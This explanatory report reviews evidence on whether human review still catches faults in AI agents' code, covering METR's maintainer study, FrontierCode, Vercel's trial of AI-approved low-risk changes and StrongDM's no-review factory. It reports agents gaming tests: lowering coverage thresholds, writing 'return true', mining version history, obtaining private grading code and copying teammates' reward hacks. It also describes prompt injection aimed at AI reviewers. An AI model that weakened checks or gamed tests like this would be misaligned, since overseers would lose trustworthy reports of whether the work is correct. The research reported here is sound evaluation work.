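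The closest experiments mostly test whether an "AI" label changes people's judgment. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants reviewed a set of changes and could accept or reject a proposed revision within it. The researchers varied whether the code was simple or complex, whether the revision was correct, and whether it was labeled as coming from a person or an AI. Participants accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect.

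*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026) reported a similar result about labels. Each participant reviewed four pieces of code, two of them with a note that the author had used AI, and rated qualities such as readability and security. The author's apparent seniority biased the reviews, but the AI note did not. The note was a single line in the message accompanying the code, so some participants may have overlooked it.

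Older experiments are less consistent. Rahman and colleagues describe one in which 37 students accepted slightly fewer changes when the label named a machine as the author. In another, 28 students checked and repaired code written by a language model, and those who knew its origin put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better. That experiment did use AI-written code, but it measured repair rather than pull request review. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) measured how well 29 professional developers identified problems in code, but it varied whether they had an automatically generated review and did not compare AI-written code with human-written code.

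None of these experiments measures what share of the faults in an agent's pull request a reviewer finds. Labelling code as AI-written is no substitute for using code an AI wrote, because an AI's mistakes may be harder to see than a person's even if reviewers treat both authors alike. An adequate experiment would take changes that agents and people had written for similar tasks, establish the faults in each, give experienced reviewers a realistic amount of time, and count the faults they found. It would have to use faults that the agent's own tests miss. It would also need a group that tested the same changes without reading them, as Basili and Selby's experiment had, to show which faults only readers catch.

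Whether human review finds the faults in AI-written code is therefore untested. A team that has to decide now can still use the result on complexity. People accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex, but did about equally well however it was labelled, so asking agents for simpler changes may help reviewers more than marking the changes as AI-written.

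## AI-written patches that pass the tests but fail review

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) comes close to measuring what human review adds after tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked the maintainers of three open-source projects whether they would merge AI-written patches (sets of code changes) that had already passed their tests. The maintainers turned down about half, though only some of their objections were about faults in how the code behaved.

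### METR's study of maintainers

The patches were attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how it works. A model receives a real issue (a bug report or request) and the code from before the issue was resolved. It writes a patch without seeing the tests. The patch succeeds only if it passes both the tests that check whether the issue is resolved, which the old code fails, and the tests that the old code already passes.

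METR recruited two maintainers from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from the documentation generator Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches, of which 265 had passed the tests, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The AI-written patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and autumn 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch, though they could sometimes have guessed.

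Maintainers can disagree about the same code, so METR used the human-written patches as a control. The four maintainers would have merged 68 per cent of them, so METR treated 68 per cent as a perfect score. A model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted would score 50. On this scale, the models' merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test pass rates. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points, and the maintainers accepted between a third and a half of the AI-written patches that had passed the tests.

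The human patches had an advantage because they were finished versions that the projects had already accepted, while each agent had one attempt and no feedback. METR thinks better instructions would probably fix many of the problems. But METR also helped the agents by removing their leftover debugging files and telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests. The gap varied from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest, where one maintainer made all the decisions. The human patches changed only about 17 lines on average, so the results may not apply to larger changes.

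### Faults and other reasons for rejection

For each patch they rejected, the maintainers said whether the main reason was that it failed to resolve the issue, broke other code, or was poor in quality, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. If the maintainer was right, either of the first two reasons shows that the tests missed a functional error, but an objection to quality doesn't. METR charts the reasons for each model but gives no overall total. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors.

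The maintainers worked without their projects' automated checks, so they may have been mistaken about some faults and missed others in patches they accepted. Their reviews therefore don't show that half of the passing patches had hidden bugs.

The reasons maintainers rejected patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional failures among its passing patches. Claude Opus 4 had fewer patches that failed the tests and more whose only problem was quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

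A patch can have quality problems that no test of current behaviour could reveal. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asked for a single function to print all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning, then sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. Users see the same text either way, but if someone later changes the function to write to a log file, only the first line of a long warning will go there.

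### How newer models have done

The newest model in METR's study dates from September 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. METR found only weak evidence that merge rates were rising more slowly than test scores, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when it counted only models that had led the field at their release. *Are LLMs not getting better?*, an essay written soon after the study, argued from its results that LLMs had not become better programmers for over a year, but five models are thin evidence for that claim.

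Better evidence on newer models comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark made by Cognition, which also makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote its tasks and decided what a patch must do before they would merge it. A patch that misses any requirement scores zero. If it meets them all, its score also depends on qualities such as readability. On the 50 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score in June 2026, at 13.4 per cent. Later that month, Claude Fable 5 reached 29.3 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*.

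Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) followed in October with larger tasks and stricter criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 per cent, GPT-6 Astra 42.8 per cent, and Kimi K3, the lowest of the eight models listed, 17.7 per cent. These figures aren't comparable with METR's, because the tasks are harder and the score is not the share of patches that maintainers would merge. Maintainers also don't read each patch. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the previous version graded patches using tests that the agent can't see and criteria written by maintainers.

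Some of the new criteria target functional faults that the request doesn't mention. If an issue reports a bug in one part of the code and a neighbouring part has the same bug, the agent has to fix both. A test based on the issue alone would cover only the reported bug.

FrontierCode also offers some evidence that people miss faults. In 80 per cent of the tasks, Cognition's model answer differs from the change the project originally merged, and its checks often found subtle edge cases in the merged versions. In one project, an AI agent found a security vulnerability in the merged code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers.

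### How a passing test suite can mislead

Suppose the web shop's price import crashes on "1,250.00", and a coding agent submits this fix with two tests:

```python
def parse_price(text):
    return float(text.replace(",", ""))

assert parse_price("18.50") == 18.50
assert parse_price("1,250.00") == 1250.00
```

The function removes any commas and converts the rest to a number, so both tests pass. But Swedish prices use a comma where British prices use a decimal point. When the shop's first Swedish supplier sends a price list, a whisk priced at "249,50" kronor goes on sale for 24,950. The old code would have crashed on that price, and someone would have noticed.

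Test suites often leave out a case like this. Snowflake's *Arctic-SWE* includes an audit of three public collections of tasks for training coding agents. For each task, Snowflake gave an AI agent the correct patch and the tests, and told it to write a plausible wrong fix that would still pass. The agent succeeded on 5,351 of the 17,861 tasks that had passed the usual checks, or 30 per cent. One task asked for something called `EnumMeta` to be renamed `EnumType`. The tests only checked that the new name could be imported, so one line passed all 20 of them:

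```python
EnumType = EnumMeta
```

This adds a second name and leaves the old one in place. An agent trying to fool the tests will find gaps that an honest attempt might never encounter, so 30 per cent isn't the rate at which agents submit wrong patches. But Snowflake also trained a model twice on 4,889 of the tasks that had weak tests, once with the original tests and once with stronger ones. At the same point in training, the model trained with the original tests passed them on every attempt for 40.9 per cent of the tasks, compared with 29.0 per cent for the model trained with the stronger tests. Snowflake attributes the difference to wrong fixes that the original tests let through. The model trained with the stronger tests also did better on new problems.

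As with the discount rule, an agent that writes code and its tests can make the same mistake in both. The evidence on how often this happens is mostly anecdotal. In *How I've been using Claude Code*, MacIver says Claude drafts about 90 per cent of his code for Hegel, a software-testing library. When he asked Claude to fill the gaps in Hegel's test suite, so many of the tests were poor that he gave up on making them fit to merge. On another project, Claude misdiagnosed a bug and wrote two tests that reproduced it. MacIver kept one, after rewriting much of it.

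FrontierCode checks for empty tests by running the agent's tests on the old code and requiring them to fail. This catches tests that would pass with or without the agent's change. It wouldn't help the web shop, though. The "1,250.00" test fails on the old code, as it should, but the suite still doesn't test a Swedish price.

An agent can also weaken the checks. MacIver's team requires Hegel's tests to execute every line of code, but he discovered that Claude had lowered the requirement for one part of the project to 30 per cent. The change had got through early on, when the team reviewed less carefully. Claude also tries to exclude code from the requirement when it finds the code hard to test. The team now uses a script that prevents the number of untested lines from rising, and instructs agents not to edit the script without a person's permission. MacIver reports that this works most of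 the time, and that he hasn't found a better solution than human review. Even the full requirement has limits, since the web shop's two tests execute every line of `parse_price`.

Snowflake found that agents can get round tests without changing them. Many training tasks come with a version history that contains the later fix. In one training run, the share of attempts in which the agent searched the history rose from about 5 per cent to 99 per cent within 200 steps. In a separate check, an agent took a shortcut through the history or the internet in 19 of 60 trials, which raised its score by 15 percentage points. Snowflake now removes the history and blocks internet access. Held-out scenarios need similar isolation, especially at a company like StrongDM, where no human reads the code.

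### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also fail patches that work. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details that the issue didn't mention. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a patch that solves the problem but gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for behaviour that the issue didn't ask for. One set of tests came from a pull request that fixed three issues, but the model was told about only one of them.

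OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, so the flaws are probably less common in the rest of the benchmark. The flaws it found affect about 16 per cent of the full 500 problems. A model can also pass strict tests because it remembers details of the software. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model mentioned a setting that the tests required but the issue didn't, and recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

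OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are broken too. The engineers who reviewed the tasks found overly strict tests and, in 9.4 per cent of the tasks, tests that would pass an incomplete fix. An independent audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, classed 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks as unsolvable because the request was ambiguous or the tests were too narrow.

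These audits slightly weaken METR's result. METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests, partly because a small check found a valid patch among the failures for only one of 27 issues. If the tests reject correct code more often than that, maintainers would have merged some of the failed patches, and the true gap is less than 24 points. The share of passing patches that maintainers rejected would stay the same.

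A test that is too strict wastes a team's time and gives an agent a reason to edit it. If the agent edits it, someone has to decide whether the agent corrected a bad test or weakened a good one. The diff alone may not be enough to tell, because the answer depends on what the team wanted the software to do.

### Security and Cloudflare's vinext

Passing tests of ordinary features is weak evidence that software is secure, because attackers look for uses that nobody planned. In February 2026 Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, released vinext, an AI-built replacement for the popular web framework Next.js that offers developers the same functions. The AI worked against a large test suite that checked whether those functions behaved as they do in Next.js.

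Outsiders soon found vulnerabilities. Guillermo Rauch, chief executive of Vercel, which develops Next.js, posted as @rauchg that Vercel had found and reported seven: two critical, two high-severity, two medium and one low. Vercel competes with Cloudflare, and Rauch didn't describe the flaws or how Vercel found them in the post.

Hacktron, a security firm, ran its own tool on vinext to look for flaws outside the tested behaviour. In *Hacking Cloudflare Vinext*, it argues that most of vinext's tests described features to reproduce, while vulnerabilities tend to arise where parts of the software interact in ways that nobody tested. It raises the possibility that the middleware, which runs before a page loads and often checks that the user has logged in, and the router, which chooses the page, interpret the same web address differently. An attacker might then find an address that the middleware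 treats as public but the router sends to a private page, even if each part passes its own tests.

Hacktron also points out that many Next.js features are secure because someone found a vulnerability and the developers fixed it. A reimplementation doesn't inherit those fixes unless a test requires them. But it can also avoid some of the original's flaws. Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) states that none of a group of vulnerabilities disclosed that May affected the latest release of vinext.

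The case shows that compatibility tests can't replace security testing. The same limit applies to Bun's million-line rewrite, which its developers accepted based on its test suite. The case is weaker evidence for reviewing every change, because Hacktron examined the whole framework after its release, and it is unclear whether reviewers reading the AI's changes one at a time would have found the same flaws.

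### Validation that goes beyond examples

Most of the tests described so far give the program one input and compare the result with one expected answer. A team that relies on release-level validation can use stronger methods, which cover inputs nobody has listed.

In fuzzing, a tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs, many of them malformed, and checks for crashes and other obvious failures. It would quickly find that `parse_price` crashes on an empty line or on "£12". It would miss a whisk priced at 24,950 kronor, because the program runs normally and only the price is wrong.

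Property-based testing could catch that fault. A developer states a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool generates inputs that might break it. For the web shop, the rule could be that writing any price in a supplier's national format and reading it back gives the same price. The tool would soon generate a Swedish price that breaks the rule. The developer doesn't have to think of 249,50, but does have to include Swedish suppliers in the inputs the tool can generate.

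People who specialise in these methods may still read the code. Two people review every change to Hegel, a property-based testing library, including the person who asked Claude to write it. They read the tests at least as thoroughly as the code. MacIver once gave Claude a detailed specification for carrying many separate conversations over one connection. Claude called the design too complicated and sent every message through the channel meant for control messages. A test that checked only whether messages arrived might have passed. MacIver reads code less closely when less is at stake. He has only skimmed Claude's code for a data structure he has no immediate use for, and relies on inventing new tests, which the code keeps passing.

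A formal proof can cover more inputs than any tool could try. Someone states a property of the code in mathematical language, and a proof checker verifies each step of an argument that the code has that property. Nobody needs to trust whoever wrote the argument, because the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. The difficulty has been the amount of work, as the proofs for the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with a partner, Theorem, and in some cases Claude first fixed bugs it had found.

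These proofs cover only the properties and conditions they state. For a library that runs on RISC-V chips, Claude proved that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof doesn't cover larger inputs, or software that uses the library for several tasks at once, because the test programs do one thing at a time. A program without memory errors can also still do the wrong thing. For example, the web shop could prove that `parse_price` never misuses memory and still charge 24,950 kronor for a whisk.

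To prove that the prices are right, someone would have to define the right price for each supplier's format, and a person would have to check that the definition matches what the shop wants. Checking the definition could still take much less reading than checking the code, and the shop could reuse the definition each time an agent rewrites the import.

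## Vercel's trial of merging low-risk changes without human review

In June 2026 Monperrus, a software engineering researcher in Stockholm, argued that companies should stop requiring a person to approve every change. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a limited trial of this idea, in which an AI agent approved the changes it had labelled low-risk. Nobody reverted any of them, but the trial was too small to show that review made no difference.

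### Monperrus's argument and the replies

Monperrus first claims that AI reviewers can serve every purpose of review at lower cost. They can look for defects, enforce conventions and explain each change to the team, and they don't get tired. He then claims that human approval of agents' code gives false assurance, because hurried reviewers don't really examine it. Finally, he claims that human review is no longer worth the time it takes. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 per cent of their working hours on it, and a change can wait more than a day for a response. The hours and delays stay the same while better AI reviewers leave fewer faults for people to find.

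Under his proposal, an independent agent would review each change and call in a person if it was unsure or the risk was above a set level. He would keep human approval for the riskiest and regulated changes, so the dispute is mostly about routine ones.

Monperrus's paper states a position and reports no new data. Its main evidence of what agents can do is that their SWE-bench scores rose from under 2 per cent to over 70 per cent in about two years. Those scores measure how often agents write patches that pass tests, but METR's maintainers rejected about half of such patches. The cost argument depends instead on the share of faults that a person would still catch after an AI review. Monperrus thinks this share is shrinking but gives no estimate of it.

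He answers several objections. An AI reviewer may confidently approve a faulty change, so he suggests running several agents based on different models and requiring them to agree. A model may also overlook the kinds of security flaw it tends to write, so he would give security checks to specialised models. He has no full answer to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the AI reviewer in the code. For example, a model might follow a comment that reads "approve this change", which wouldn't fool a person.

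Crosley, who runs a similar set of AI reviewers on his own code, agrees in *Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review* that people should stop inspecting diffs line by line. But he thinks every change of any substance needs human judgment, because someone has to decide what "correct" means before an agent can check for it. An AI reviewer with the web shop's specification could catch "more than 50", but it couldn't determine whether gift cards should count. In Crosley's own examples, his AI reviewer found an overstatement in each of two blog posts, and he had to work out the accurate version.

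In *Is Code Review Dead?*, Finster advises people who review agents' code for business logic to learn to test that logic instead. He would also leave checks of fixed rules to ordinary tools, which are much cheaper to run than agents.

When Monperrus wrote, open-source projects were moving the other way, toward more human review. In a sample of GitHub projects, Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to near the rate for human-written ones, about 14 per cent, by early 2026. This finding depends on who counts as a reviewer, because for 40 per cent of the agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had run the agent.

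### How the trial worked

Vercel ran the trial on a repository that holds its marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages, customer dashboards and internal tools. The repository receives more than 400 pull requests a week, and every one used to need a person's approval. Changes took an average of 29 hours to go from ready for review to merged. Reviewers approved more than half of the changes without a comment, and 18 per cent in under five minutes. Vercel concluded that most reviews weren't catching anything, although a reviewer can read a change carefully and still approve it without comment.

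Google's Gemini language model now reads each pull request's diff, title and description and labels the request high-risk or low-risk. Changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure are high-risk. Styling, documentation, tests, refactors and features that are still switched off are low-risk. The model has to quote lines from the diff before labeling it, which is meant to stop the model from relying on the title.

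Two fixed rules override the model. A change to 100 or more files always counts as high-risk, and a change to certain protected files always needs a person's approval.

The trial had three phases. In the first, the labels were only informational, and Vercel spent about three weeks adjusting its instructions to the model. The agent then began posting each label with its reasons, and engineers could report mistakes. In the last, the agent approved low-risk changes itself. Authors could still ask for a human review but no longer had to wait for one.

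Vercel decided in advance to stop the trial if reverts rose above 5.1 per cent of changes or rollbacks above 7.2 a week, each three times the usual rate, or if the team came to oppose the system. The revert limit was loose, because people would have had to revert about 6 per cent of the unreviewed changes to reach it if other changes were reverted at their usual rate. Vercel also used a stricter threshold of 1 per cent for the unreviewed changes alone.

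The agent decides whether to approve a change based on its risk label. Vercel doesn't describe the agent checking changes for bugs, so it would approve a low-risk change that made a button the wrong colour. The trial therefore tests whether low-risk changes can go without review, not whether AI can do the reviewing.

### What no reverts in 671 changes can show

The results for low-risk changes are below. The interval for the reviewed group was calculated for this report, using Vercel's method for the other group.

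| Low-risk changes | No human review | Reviewed by choice |
|---|---|---|
| Number merged | 671 | 513 |
| Number reverted | 0 | 2 |
| Revert rate | 0% | 0.39% |
| 95% interval for the rate | 0% to 0.6% | 0.1% to 1.4% |
| Median time to merge | 0.5 hours | 2.3 hours |

None of the 671 changes was reverted, but their true revert rate could still be above zero. If it were 0.6 per cent, a group of that size would have no reverts about 2 per cent of the time. A rate much above 0.6 per cent is therefore unlikely, but the trial was too small to distinguish 0.1 per cent from 0.4 per cent.

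The difference between the groups could easily be luck. Suppose that all 1,184 changes were equally likely to be reverted. The chance that both reverts fell in the reviewed group is

(513 ÷ 1,184) × (512 ÷ 1,183) ≈ 0.19

or about 19 per cent. So the trial doesn't show that the unreviewed changes were safer. Nor does it show that review was useless, because reverts were too rare to reveal a modest benefit. If skipping review doubled the revert rate from 0.4 to 0.8 per cent, a trial would need nearly 6,000 changes in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

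Changes also weren't assigned to the two groups at random. An author who felt unsure about a change had more reason to ask for a review, so the reviewed changes may have been riskier to begin with. Review could then have removed some faults and still left the two groups looking similar. And 70 per cent of the voluntary reviews contained no comments, so the trial mostly compares unreviewed changes with changes whose reviewers left no comments.

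Reverts also miss many faults. A mistake in the documentation might go unnoticed for months, and engineers often correct a small fault with another change instead of a revert. Reviewers formally requested changes on 0.9 per cent of low-risk pull requests, but only 0.2 per cent were reverted. Some of those requests may have been about faults that would never have led to a revert. At 400 pull requests a week, the trial also probably lasted weeks rather than months, so faults in the later changes had little time to surface.

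Vercel sells the agent it used, so it has a commercial interest in the result. It also didn't report AI-written changes separately, although their growing number was one of its reasons for changing the process. Agents may have written many of the 671 changes or only a few, so the trial can't show that AI-written changes are safe to merge without human review.

The better-supported result is that the classifier picked out changes people seldom revert. The usual revert rate across the whole repository was 1.7 per cent, about ten times the rate for low-risk changes, so there was little for a reviewer to prevent in a typical low-risk change.

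### What happened to the high-risk changes

Sending reviewers fewer changes is meant to give them more time for the high-risk ones. At Vercel, the typical reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to about five. Large high-risk changes got their first review after 9.0 hours, down from 24.7. The share of high-risk changes on which a review raised a security concern rose from 6.3 to 27.2 per cent.

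This suggests that people reviewed risky changes more carefully, but the agent had also started posting warnings on those changes, which may have prompted some of the concerns. Rubber-stamping of high-risk changes fell only slightly, from 12.4 to 11.9 per cent. If reviewers had been hurrying mainly because of their workload, it should have fallen further.

Only one rollback in the trial followed an incident. It involved a change to how the site redirects visitors, which the classifier had labelled high-risk and a person had reviewed and approved. Vercel reasonably counts this as a success for the classifier, but the fault still reached users. Flagging a risky change for human review therefore doesn't guarantee that the fault will be caught. Vercel doesn't report how many faulty high-risk changes reviewers stopped, so the trial doesn't show how often review fails.

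The classifier also makes the more dangerous mistake of labelling risky changes low-risk. It labelled 93 per cent of data-integrity changes and 92 per cent of security changes high-risk, so it missed about one in 13. The agent could approve the missed changes unless they touched a protected file or were very large. Some risks don't appear in the diff. The engineer who switched the web shop's prices from pounds to pence might have described her change as a refactor, and the discount rule it broke isn't in her diff.

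An attacker could try to get a dangerous change labelled low-risk. Vercel strips out invisible characters that could carry hidden instructions, gives the model no tools, and never lets the agent approve changes from new contributors. Vercel says a successful attack could at worst get one low-risk change approved, but this understates the problem because the approved change would be a high-risk one made to look low-risk. The fixed rules are a better defence against this attack because no wording in a pull request can alter them.

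Routing changes by risk still looks sensible for styling and documentation, where a mistake usually has limited effects and is easy to undo. The practitioners whose writing Agarwal and colleagues studied also expect it to shorten waiting times, whereas requiring human review of every change lengthens them. For anything riskier, the AI would have to find faults as well as sort changes by risk.

### What AI reviewers find

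Zhong and colleagues counted 88,011 edits suggested by AI reviewers on GitHub and 25,673 suggested by people. Developers adopted 16.6 per cent of the AI suggestions and 56.5 per cent of the human ones, or about 14,600 and 14,500 edits. By that measure, AI reviewers contributed as much as people did, although developers also had to deal with about 73,000 AI suggestions that they didn't adopt. The adopted AI suggestions tended to make the code longer and slightly more complex, while the adopted human ones tended to simplify it.

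Like Czerwonka and colleagues' count of comments at Microsoft, an adoption rate can't measure what share of the faults a reviewer found. The adoption data also end in November 2025, and the models have improved since.

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compared the outcomes of agent-written pull requests after different kinds of review. Projects merged 45 per cent of the 281 pull requests that only automated reviewers had commented on, and 68 per cent of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. The researchers attribute much of the difference to noisy comments. They searched the comments on 98 abandoned pull requests for words that suggest a serious problem. In 60 per cent of those pull requests, fewer than a third of the comments contained such words.

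This is weak evidence against AI reviewers. The study didn't measure noise in the merged pull requests, which may have been just as noisy. Maintainers have little reason to comment on a change they don't want, so a lack of interest could explain both the missing human comments and the failure to merge. Some of the "agents" were also older scanning tools that look for known patterns. GitHub's security scanner was the one that appeared most often among the abandoned changes.

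Anthropic's figures for its own tool look much better. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a system that sends several agents to look for bugs in each pull request and then tries to filter out false alarms. The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16 per cent to 54 per cent after the company started using it. Engineers marked fewer than 1 per cent of the findings as incorrect. In one case, the tool warned that a one-line change would have broken the login system of a live service, and the engineer said they wouldn't have noticed.

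Those figures come from Anthropic, which sells the tool, and an engineer who ignores a wrong finding may not mark it as wrong. Anthropic also doesn't say how many bugs the tool missed. People still approve the changes. A review costs $15 to $25 on average, so covering Vercel's 400 pull requests a week would cost $6,000 to $10,000, compared with about $51 for Vercel's risk labels.

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) does measure how often AI reviewers miss problems that human reviewers found. Its tests are based on human reviewers' comments on real pull requests. An AI reviewer commented on the original change, a coding agent revised the code using those comments, and the tests showed whether the revision addressed the human reviewer's concern. Four review tools, including Claude Code and Codex, together addressed only about 40 per cent of the concerns.

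The true overlap is probably higher, because the tests could fail an AI reviewer that found the same problem as a person but suggested a different fix. In one project, a person objected that a database field could hold only 200 characters and wanted to remove the limit. Claude Code noticed the same limit but suggested raising it, and failed the test. AI reviewers also got no credit for finding problems that people had missed. Even so, the results suggest that in early 2026, AI reviewers and people noticed rather different problems, and a team that dropped human review would have missed some of the problems people caught.

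### Whether a second model sees what the first one missed

Monperrus's proposal depends on reviewers that don't all miss the same faults. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, a third of them code. Two separate reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7 per cent of the errors. One review by Opus 4.6 and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 per cent.

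Two reviews found more of the same errors when one model did both. In that case, 52 per cent of the errors found by either review were found by both, compared with 37 to 46 per cent when the models differed. Less overlap means that fewer faults escape, as in the earlier calculation with 100 faults. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so Song can't tell whether the gain came from using a different model or a better one. The mixed pair still missed 43 per cent of the errors.

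The better model seems to matter a lot. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming problems and then review them. The reviewer could rewrite a solution but couldn't run it. These are the shares of final solutions that passed hidden tests:

| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
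| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's work, it repaired three solutions and broke 13. When Claude reviewed its own work, it repaired three and broke three. Claude's review of GPT-5.5's work was the most successful, but Claude working alone still had a higher pass rate at about half the cost. Running tests after the review would have caught some of the broken solutions. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes a related problem, in which more elaborate instructions can make models criticise correct code more often.

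A model can also state the facts that prove its code wrong and still approve the code. In *Articulate but Wrong* (2026), models converted programs from Python 2 to Python 3, which divides whole numbers differently. One model explained the difference correctly but still concluded that the result would stay the same. Self-review caught about 68 per cent of such silent changes in behaviour, ranging from none for one model to all for another.

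When models review their own code leniently, favouritism doesn't seem to be the reason. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own solutions over DeepSeek's more often than other models did, but much of the difference came from its preference for code with written explanations. When the researchers removed these style differences, no model showed a significant preference for its own work. A team therefore can't expect to fix shared blind spots just by hiding who wrote the code.

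### When agents work in teams

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied a risk that reviewing one change at a time can miss. He gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. He told them to report impossible tasks and forbade them to write code just to pass the test. In the web shop, the equivalent would be an agent adding a special case to return 46 because a test wrongly expected a £50 basket to cost £46.

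When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated like this. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94 per cent of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid then added an AI reviewer that used the same model as the coding agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. It approved only one of 172 cheats. So a model can reliably catch a fault that it often commits itself, at least when a rule describes the fault clearly. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat, nearly always marked as rejected, also cheated. Rejected pull requests normally stay visible, so even a reviewer that judges each change correctly can leave a bad example for other agents to find.

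Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. The problems were also small, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. He recommends that systems mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, which is another reason to use held-out scenarios.

In Vaid's experiments, the reviewer at least caught the fault in the work it was reviewing. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied a problem with a program as a whole. They asked agents to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but no program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

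A program written by a single agent usually caught a larger share of sepsis cases than one written by a team, in which a manager divided the program into eight parts and gave each to a different agent. The gap was about 59 percentage points when all the agents ran on Claude Mythos Preview, 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less with two older models.

Adding review didn't reliably close the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each agent its own reviewer, having the agents review one another, and having the manager review everything. They then repeated all three with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. The best approach was to have the manager write a safety document at the start and put one agent in charge of the finished program's safety, with permission to change any file.

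The teams' agents were less likely to run the finished program, and less likely to fix a danger when they saw one. Those differences statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap, but they explained less in a second task, a news recommender, where the gap was smaller. The experiments used only Claude models and measured a choice between safety and cost, so the results may not carry over to ordinary bugs. But the web shop's refund fault is similar in that no single part of the code is wrong. Another AI reviewer on each diff might well miss it, but an agent told to buy and return £60 of saucepans would find it.

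## StrongDM's rule that no human reads the code

Vercel let low-risk changes merge without a human reader, but StrongDM, which sells software that controls who can log in to a company's systems, went much further. In July 2025 its chief technology officer, Justin McCarthy, and two engineers, Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan, formed a team to build software without writing any of it by hand. The following February, McCarthy (2026) published the team's two rules in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*: people must not write code, and they must not review it.

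The team calls its system a software factory. StrongDM's *Techniques* compares the code to the weights of a machine-learning model, internal numbers that people can't usefully read. The team judges its code the way people judge a model, by what it does. Validating the whole release therefore has to provide any confidence that a reviewer might have given.

### How the factory works

StrongDM's *Core Philosophy* calls the starting point a seed, which can be a full specification, a few sentences, a screenshot or an existing codebase. People also decide on the scenarios, each describing a user's task from beginning to end. Coding agents write the software and run it through the scenarios, and a language model judges whether the user would have got what they wanted. When a scenario fails, the agents change the code and try again, until the scenarios pass and keep passing.

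The team first tried ordinary tests. The agents soon took shortcuts, such as writing `return true`, which passes a narrow test but does nothing useful. An agent that can edit the tests can also rewrite them to match its code, much as Claude lowered the coverage requirement in MacIver's project. So StrongDM often keeps its scenarios outside the codebase. McCarthy likens them to a holdout set in machine learning, data that developers keep out of training so that a model can't score well by memorising it.

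Agents can still learn something about what the hidden scenarios require from the failures reported back to them, and after fifty rounds they may have fitted the code to those scenarios and little else. A careful team would keep a second set of scenarios whose results never go back to the agents, but McCarthy doesn't describe one. The hidden files also need protection, since OpenAI says agents in a July 2026 OpenAI evaluation obtained private grading code.

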